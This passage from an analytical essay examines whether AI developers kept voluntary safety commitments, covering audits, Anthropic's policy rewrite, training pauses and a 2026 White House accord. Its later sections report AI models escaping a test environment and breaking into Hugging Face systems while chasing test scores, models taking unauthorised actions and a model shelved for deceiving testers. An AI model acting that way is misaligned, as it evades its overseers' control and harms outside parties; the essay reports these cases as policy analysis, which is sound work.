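| Self-regulation under the Clean Air Act | Government inspectors | The government | Willing companies may volunteer, so unforced promises may look too effective |
| Laws of war | The enemy | The enemy, if it had the means | Willing states may ratify, so treaties may look too effective |

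Promises held better when somebody other than the promiser could do both. As the laws of war show, this did not have to be a government, but victims who could not retaliate needed a protector who could. Selection alone is unlikely to have produced this pattern, because the distortions in the last column run in different directions. But the pattern rests on a handful of very different cases, and the one clear success among the industry codes has no comparison group.

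Detection may be the harder condition to meet. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a federal law, not the code, required companies to report each plant's emissions. They warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

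## Audits of whether AI developers kept their promises

Unlike American factories, which must report their emissions, AI developers have no duty to report on most of what they promised. Anyone checking whether they kept their word therefore has to rely mainly on what they chose to publish. Some groups have looked for evidence of what companies did, while others have graded how well companies wrote their policies, which is easier to measure but less informative.

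### Eight promises and thirty questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The three-page document set out eight commitments but did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 phrases from it into a yes-or-no indicator. The three indicators for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, were whether a company ran such tests itself, whether it brought in outside experts, and whether it covered every risk on the White House's list.

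Wang and colleagues gave a company 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase required, and 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks and news reports. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

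| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. One of them is the software company Palantir, to which Wang and colleagues give full marks elsewhere in the same paper. With full marks for Palantir, ten companies would have zero and the average would be 23 per cent, still the lowest of any commitment.

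The average score of 92 per cent for marking content is misleading because half the companies had no models that produced audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. Scale AI, which mainly supplies services to other developers, earned four of its 11 points this way. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

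### What the scores can show

One of the three indicators on model weights was whether a company gave access only to staff whose jobs required it. To score 1, the company had to state publicly that it restricted access to weights. Restrictions on data or code did not count. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI passed. Anthropic scored 0 because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning weights. But Anthropic earned a point on another indicator for security measures it was introducing for its weights, including controls that require two people to act together. A company with such controls is unlikely to let every employee copy its weights, so the zero probably reflects how Anthropic worded its policy.

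Other zeros may also reflect a lack of disclosure. The companies had promised to protect their model weights but not to explain how, and a detailed explanation could help a thief. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required them to publish anything. The Future of Life Institute, which runs a separate index of AI companies, does not grade the security of model weights, because companies so rarely disclose it.

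The promise hardly applied to some signatories. Stability AI gives away the weights of its image models, and some others mostly do not build models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but still gave these companies zeros, even though they gave a full score for marking content to a company with no audio or image models. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was that powerful, so some companies may have lost points over models the commitments did not cover.

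Wang and colleagues were sometimes generous too. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score is also weak evidence that signing changed a company's behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done so anyway to attract customers. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of its role in a task force, and the supporting source dates from 2019, four years before it signed. Estimating the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 or scores for similar companies that never signed, and Wang and colleagues have neither. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

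Wang and colleagues compare their results with an earlier check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done. From the six that replied, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming and marking content, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Those findings broadly agree with Wang and colleagues' scores, though Heikkilä's check also relied on the companies' own accounts.

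### Early signatories and forum members

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies.

These are almost the same result, because the forum's six members were all July signatories. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37 per cent, about the same as the weaker September signatories. Signing early therefore does not seem to have been enough for a high score, though this is evidence from only one company. Forum membership also earned points directly, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence on two of the information-sharing indicators. This accounts for at most seven points of the 34-point gap.

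The guidance the forum publishes on safety practices may explain part of the remaining gap. But its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write safety reports and more reason to expect scrutiny. As with Responsible Care, a simple comparison of members and non-members cannot show what joining achieved.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a later period and a broader question. Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff gathered public documents and news reports and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades on the American scale,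 where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C or C+ (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No | No |
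| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another. The top four companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google, all signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Wang and colleagues' scores show the same pattern.

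These grades measure safety, not whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek received a failing grade even though it had signed nothing at Seoul. Mistral did sign but never published its framework. The reviewers gave companies without a framework slightly higher grades for having signed safety commitments, so a company could raise its grade by making a promise it did not keep.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its priorities affect what the index measures. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence, though none of the companies had promised to endorse it. The reviewers are independent of the companies, but at least one, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

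Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said its customers can build in the safety controls they need. The objection may be fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a framework two years after promising one.

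### The Seoul promise to publish

Publishing a framework is one of the few promises that outsiders can check easily. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Seoul signatories were to release details of their danger thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Shortly after that summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

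By December 2025, eight of the 20 signatories were still missing from the list of published frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai). A more lenient count would put the number at six, because IBM had summarised its existing rules and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

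This promise may have led some companies to publish frameworks they otherwise wouldn't have. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, and by December 2025 there were twelve. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months later. A company would be unlikely to publish placeholders unless it had a deadline to meet. But lawmakers in California and the European Union were also moving towards requiring frameworks, so some companies might have written one anyway.

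### What the frameworks commit companies to

In METR's comparison, all twelve frameworks describe some form of oversight and a way to update the policy. Nine define capability thresholds, and only seven include a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities. Naver and Nvidia set conditions for halting work or release, but METR does not list either as having capability thresholds, so outsiders would struggle to tell when a halt was due. Cohere's framework deals with harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophes such as biological attacks. METR's counts do not measure whether the companies followed these policies.

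Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so inexperience only partly explains the low scores.

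Much of the weakness is in the wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

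The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached similar conclusions in 2026. They found that thresholds were rarely numerical and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. For example, OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI had not specified who made that decision. But the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this part of its index, so the two assessments are not independent.

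### Comparing frameworks with releases

A more direct test is to compare a company's framework with the models it released. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes three disputed cases:

- **xAI:** The August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. It replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
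- **Google:** Its framework required new safety tests after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first said that its existing tests covered the update, then that it had also run additional ones.
- **OpenAI:** In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its framework. Critics said this required safeguards against the model acting against its operators' wishes. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It had no robust test for that ability.

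The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases cannot show how often companies comply, but they do suggest that the wording of a commitment matters. The case against xAI is the clearest because xAI had set a numerical limit, while OpenAI could argue about what its framework meant. It is easier to catch a company breaking a precise rule, which gives its rivals a reason to keep theirs vague. No independent body could settle any of these disputes before the models were released.

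Outsiders can learn much more when a company gives them access to its systems. In 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that no one could have found by reading Anthropic's published policies. Anthropic agreed to that test, but a company with more to hide could refuse one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on compliance with frameworks remain limited and that no standard external audit exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors need secure access to non-public information so that companies are not "grading their own homework".

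### Did costly promises fare worse?

The low score for protecting model weights could mean that companies neglect expensive promises, such as good security, or that they keep their security measures secret. They have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any of their other promises.

Public reporting provides a fairer test because companies had promised to publish, so silence normally meant a broken promise. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' audit reported their models' capabilities, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only five reported safety evaluations, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. Companies were much more willing to publish information that helped to sell a model or limit their liability than results that might put customers off. The commitment let them withhold dangerous details, but they could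 have published a summary without these.

Cost does not explain every result. Paying outsiders to report flaws is cheap for companies of this size, but they averaged only 34 per cent on that commitment. No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI, which is not expensive either. Marking AI-generated content takes engineering work, yet the eight companies that needed to do it scored well. Six of them helped to run the same industry body for labelling standards, so each could expect its main rivals to bear similar costs. A promise may be easier to keep when competitors are visibly keeping it too, as with the two lords who each gave up raiding.

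The Seoul signatories' pledge to stop work on a model they cannot make safe is potentially the most expensive promise to keep. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

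## What AI developers did when restraint became costly

A promise to stop work on an unsafe model requires no sacrifice from a company until it has such a model or expects to have one soon. By early 2026 Anthropic expected to have one soon, and it dropped its pledge to pause. Over the rest of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both still held back models or paused training, mostly without having promised to.

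### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped the safeguards that more capable models would need into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, dealt mainly with people with limited resources who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

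Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. This meant delaying such models if the safeguards were not ready.

The pledge always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, of October 2024, an ordinary competitor could trigger the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation. The wording was in a footnote, and many readers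 thought the pledge was unconditional.

Anthropic also changed rules that it had found awkward to keep. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It had also designed some tests without the required safety margin below a threshold, and it dropped that requirement because nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. These changes were small, each had a sensible reason, and Anthropic added new thresholds and oversight in the same period, but it was editing rules that it had to meet itself.

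The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct at least once. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for weapons-related content. It switched them on without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. The claim that the policy pushed it to do this work is Anthropic's own, but the safeguards exist and cost money to run.

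### The rewrite of February 2026

The next thresholds would have placed greater demands on Anthropic. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed both the threshold and the pause pledge. Anthropic had already published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it was not only avoiding having to write such an explanation. The security requirements were more demanding. Higher safety levels would probably have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from well-funded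 governments, and RAND, a research institute, had described the strongest form of such protection as "currently not possible".

In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, publish a risk report every three to six months, and publish a list of safety goals that it called "not hard commitments". Protection against theft by governments now appeared only among the recommendations for the industry. If Anthropic decided to go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals were creating similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, would have to approve the risk report.

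An appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic would still delay a model. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
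| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic justified the rewrite by the danger of a close race in which some rivals are careless, and the appendix promises no delay in that situation. It promises a delay to match careful rivals only if Anthropic has evidence that they are careful, which it may not be able to get. If Anthropic had three careful rivals and an even chance of confirming that each was careful, it would confirm all three only one time in eight, and otherwise the promise would not apply. The Beauvais oath had a similar limit, but eleventh-century lords could usually see whether a neighbour had raided a village,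 while AI developers cannot easily inspect one another's safeguards.

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. It gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In the July version, it also wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic could consider a pause and still decide against it, so this adds little that anyone could enforce.

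Two of the four revisions changed the definition of a highly capable model. Under the July wording, a model does not count as highly capable if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. For example, if progress by human researchers alone had fallen to half its old speed and AI brought it back to normal, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture a sudden acceleration, whereas such a trend might just continue. That argument about risk is reasonable, but the new definition also postpones when the main promises in the appendix begin to apply.

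### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main defence is that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A commenter on the forum LessWrong illustrated this argument with numbers, below a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If a developer thinks advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 per cent chance in a rival's, then by its own estimate stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

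Every developer can believe this about itself, which weakens the argument. Suppose three companies each put the chance at 80 per cent if they lead and 60 per cent if another does, and all agree that a joint slowdown would raise it to 90. Each would prefer the slowdown, but none would stop first. They are in the same position as the two lords who would both gain from an end to raiding.

Anthropic also gives reasons that have less to do with competition. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its tests could not show whether a model was dangerous or safe, so it had a weak case for asking others to slow down. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive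 safeguards or a pause.

Critics accuse Anthropic of letting people believe its pledge was much firmer than it was. Williams and Freund partly agree. They say the exception made the pledge conditional all along, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and didn't correct that impression. They were at first rather negative about the rewrite, mainly because losing the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

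They came to see Anthropic's decision more favourably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which they had always thought unlikely. It could also have kept the pledge and used the exception, but then it would have been tempted to understate how much risk its own models added. Instead, it admitted that it would not pause alone. They prefer this honesty to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they point out that it could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that by its own logic it should campaign harder for regulation.

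Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break the pause pledge, because it changed the policy through its own procedure before any model had triggered a pause. Because Anthropic could do this, the pledge offered little protection to anyone who relied on it, just as a lord's oath would if he could withdraw it on the morning of a raid without committing perjury.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

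Before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all left themselves room to loosen their limits. OpenAI was the most specific. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to reduce safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain stricter than the rival's.

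In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It gave no test for deciding this and did not promise to announce its decision. Meta's framework of February 2025 had no such clause, but its definition of danger had a similar effect. A model reached Meta's critical threshold, where development was supposed to stop, only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model could already enable the attack, Meta's model would arguably not meet that threshold.

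OpenAI's conditions were the easiest for outsiders to check, because the company would have had to announce the change. Even so, one careless company could lead the others to weaken their safeguards. If two careful developers score 10 on some scale of safeguards and a third releases a dangerous model with a score of 2, a rule of staying stricter than the careless rival would let both careful companies drop to 3. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

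The reasoning behind these clauses resembles that of kings who ignored the papal ban on crossbows. Developers who include them are being honest about competition, and a limit is easier to keep when all rivals share it. But the people at risk have no say in whether the condition has been met.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, about six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic declined to put its new model Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it was unusually good at hacking. The company instead gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

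Nothing in Anthropic's policy seems to have required it to keep Mythos Preview off general sale. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite had removed references to cyber operations, which the company had previously only kept under assessment. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales before launching a model of the same class in June, with filters that sent some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders could easily see that Mythos Preview was not on general sale, and the selected organisations could test its abilities themselves.

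Anthropic may have decided not to sell the model to the public out of conviction, but it may also have had other motives. Selling a model that could be used to break into computer systems would have harmed many of Anthropic's own customers, who could have sued. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for its abilities. And Anthropic gave up fairly little, because it could keep using the model itself and still supply important customers.

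### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the sealed-off computing environment where the company was testing them and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges misalignment in the models and gaps in how safeguards covered internal tests. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, described the models as seeking a high test score rather than following a longer-term plan.

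*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the preceding weeks OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report whose opening Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

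The evidence that staff raised concerns is good, because the newspaper saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the same unnamed employees, and nobody can know whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. Even so, this is the clearest known case of a developer choosing a deadline over restraint. Better monitoring might have delayed a release, while the risk fell partly on companies outside the test. The warnings were private, so OpenAI's reputation was not at stake when its executives answered them.

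### An open letter and two pauses

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

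Signatories gave up little by endorsing the letter, because it asked for a mechanism that would also bind rivals and did not require anyone to stop in the meantime. Some of them ran the companies, so the letter was only partly a case of staff pressing their employers. But it showed each company that many people at its competitors wanted to slow down. A public oath can reveal the same kind of information even when it carries no penalty.

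OpenAI acted first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had slowed the release of Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some model work, and Nolan puts the pause in training at two weeks. It also said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. The threshold seems to have made OpenAI more cautious, but the company was revising the framework just as it began to restrict the company's work.

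Around the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models took unauthorised actions during tests. Four days earlier, it had said publicly that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. If the several weeks had already passed by the time of the disclosure, the pause was under way when Anthropic made that statement. Outsiders could not tell whether it was, because they learned of the pause only from the company.

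Anthropic also moved staff to security work, but not all of this cost came from the pause. According to Nolan, the transfer of about 150 product engineers began in April, months before the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also assigned model-training researchers to security work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security targets before it could return to its old work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

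### A shelved model and a delayed training run

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reports that the problem was deceptive behavior. OpenAI lost a product it had already paid to train, although it could reuse much of the research, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

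Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, but they could not check the test results or know whether the company would also have withheld a commercially stronger model. The decision came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and a day before the New York Times reported the ignored warnings. Releasing a model that had deceived its testers would have been very hard to defend to the public or in court, so even a company that did not care about safety might have withheld it.

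Anthropic's next step was to delay training, which by its own account was not a response to an incident. Amodei revealed the delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

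Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so much of the work towards stronger models continued. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

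The same group expects more from another Anthropic promise, made as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. It forecasts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. These forecasts come from a model of events that have not happened, and the group that made them wants a much longer pause. The forecasts also measure only lost time. If six weeks of work made the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth more than two or three days.

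Outsiders had no way to confirm the delay. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose such a trick. That is plausible, since Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns, but the employee would have to know the original schedule and be willing to speak. Anthropic has also begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They would be better placed to check if Anthropic lets them see its training plans.

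### Why the companies held back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that restraint can benefit a company through a "Race to the Top", in which responsible behaviour attracts good employees and rivals copy it to compete for them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take an interest in the practice. If he is right, conviction and self-interest favour the same behaviour, and it is almost impossible for outsiders to tell which one motivates a company. His evidence is his own observations, and he accepts that commercial competition pushes companies in the opposite direction.

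Skilled researchers have a power over AI developers that villagers lacked over a castellan, because they can take their skills to a competitor. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI when it announced its August pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. But staff can object only to what they know about. In July Anthropic replaced its requirement that all regular-clearance staff receive fully unredacted risk reports with a minimum of 200 employees, saying some of the information was too sensitive to share widely. The two OpenAI employees knew about the danger and privately told the right people, but they lacked the numbers and publicity of the staff who signed the July letter.

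The summer pauses may have come from fear for reputation, since they followed embarrassing incidents while both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. Fear of liability probably contributed too. Marcus, a critic, predicts that the ignored warnings would be prominent evidence in any lawsuit over the break-in, though no court had tested this. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a developer acted from conviction, because no scandal had forced it. But it was also the hardest of these steps to verify, and Lifland estimates that it did little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

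All the training pauses and delays were short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's lasted several weeks in the summer and at least six weeks in the winter. None lasted longer than the few months that usually separate the leading companies, and in 2026 neither company stopped long enough for a close rival to build a lasting lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

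## Putting enforcement behind AI commitments

In 2026 AI companies decided for themselves when to pause and for how long. Governments, courts and the industry have several ways to limit that discretion. These differ in who would notice a breach, who would rule on it, what the offender would lose and whether anyone has yet imposed that loss.

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies that day to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the first signatories of the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

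*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its frontier models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

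Under the accord, a company's own staff and an auditor it has hired would check for breaches, and its own directors would rule on them. The accord names no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The companies risked only their reputations, whereas the lords at Poitiers had handed over hostages.

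The auditor's position is the weakest part of the design, because an auditor who wants the company's business again next year has a reason to be lenient. The founders of medieval chantries had compliance checked by someone who would gain land by finding a breach. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, which would at least inform someone outside the company of a breach.

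In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves questions unanswered. One argument for a voluntary standard is that companies can adopt it quickly. The clause on hacking responded to break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed only that summer, and few legislatures could have acted so fast. The six companies also made the same promise on the same day, so each has some reason to expect its main American rivals to bear similar burdens. Audits also leave records that a court or a later regulator could demand.

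Rugaber and colleagues also quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's break-ins. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to, so it may change little even if they comply fully. Terms such as "robust internal controls" also leave plenty of room for argument about what counts as compliance.

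Trump's adviser David Sacks replied that existing law would punish companies that neglected safety. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The government's willingness to act is also in doubt. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. Nobody has shown that the money led to leniency, but an enforcer who depends on donations from the people he polices has a reason to be lenient.

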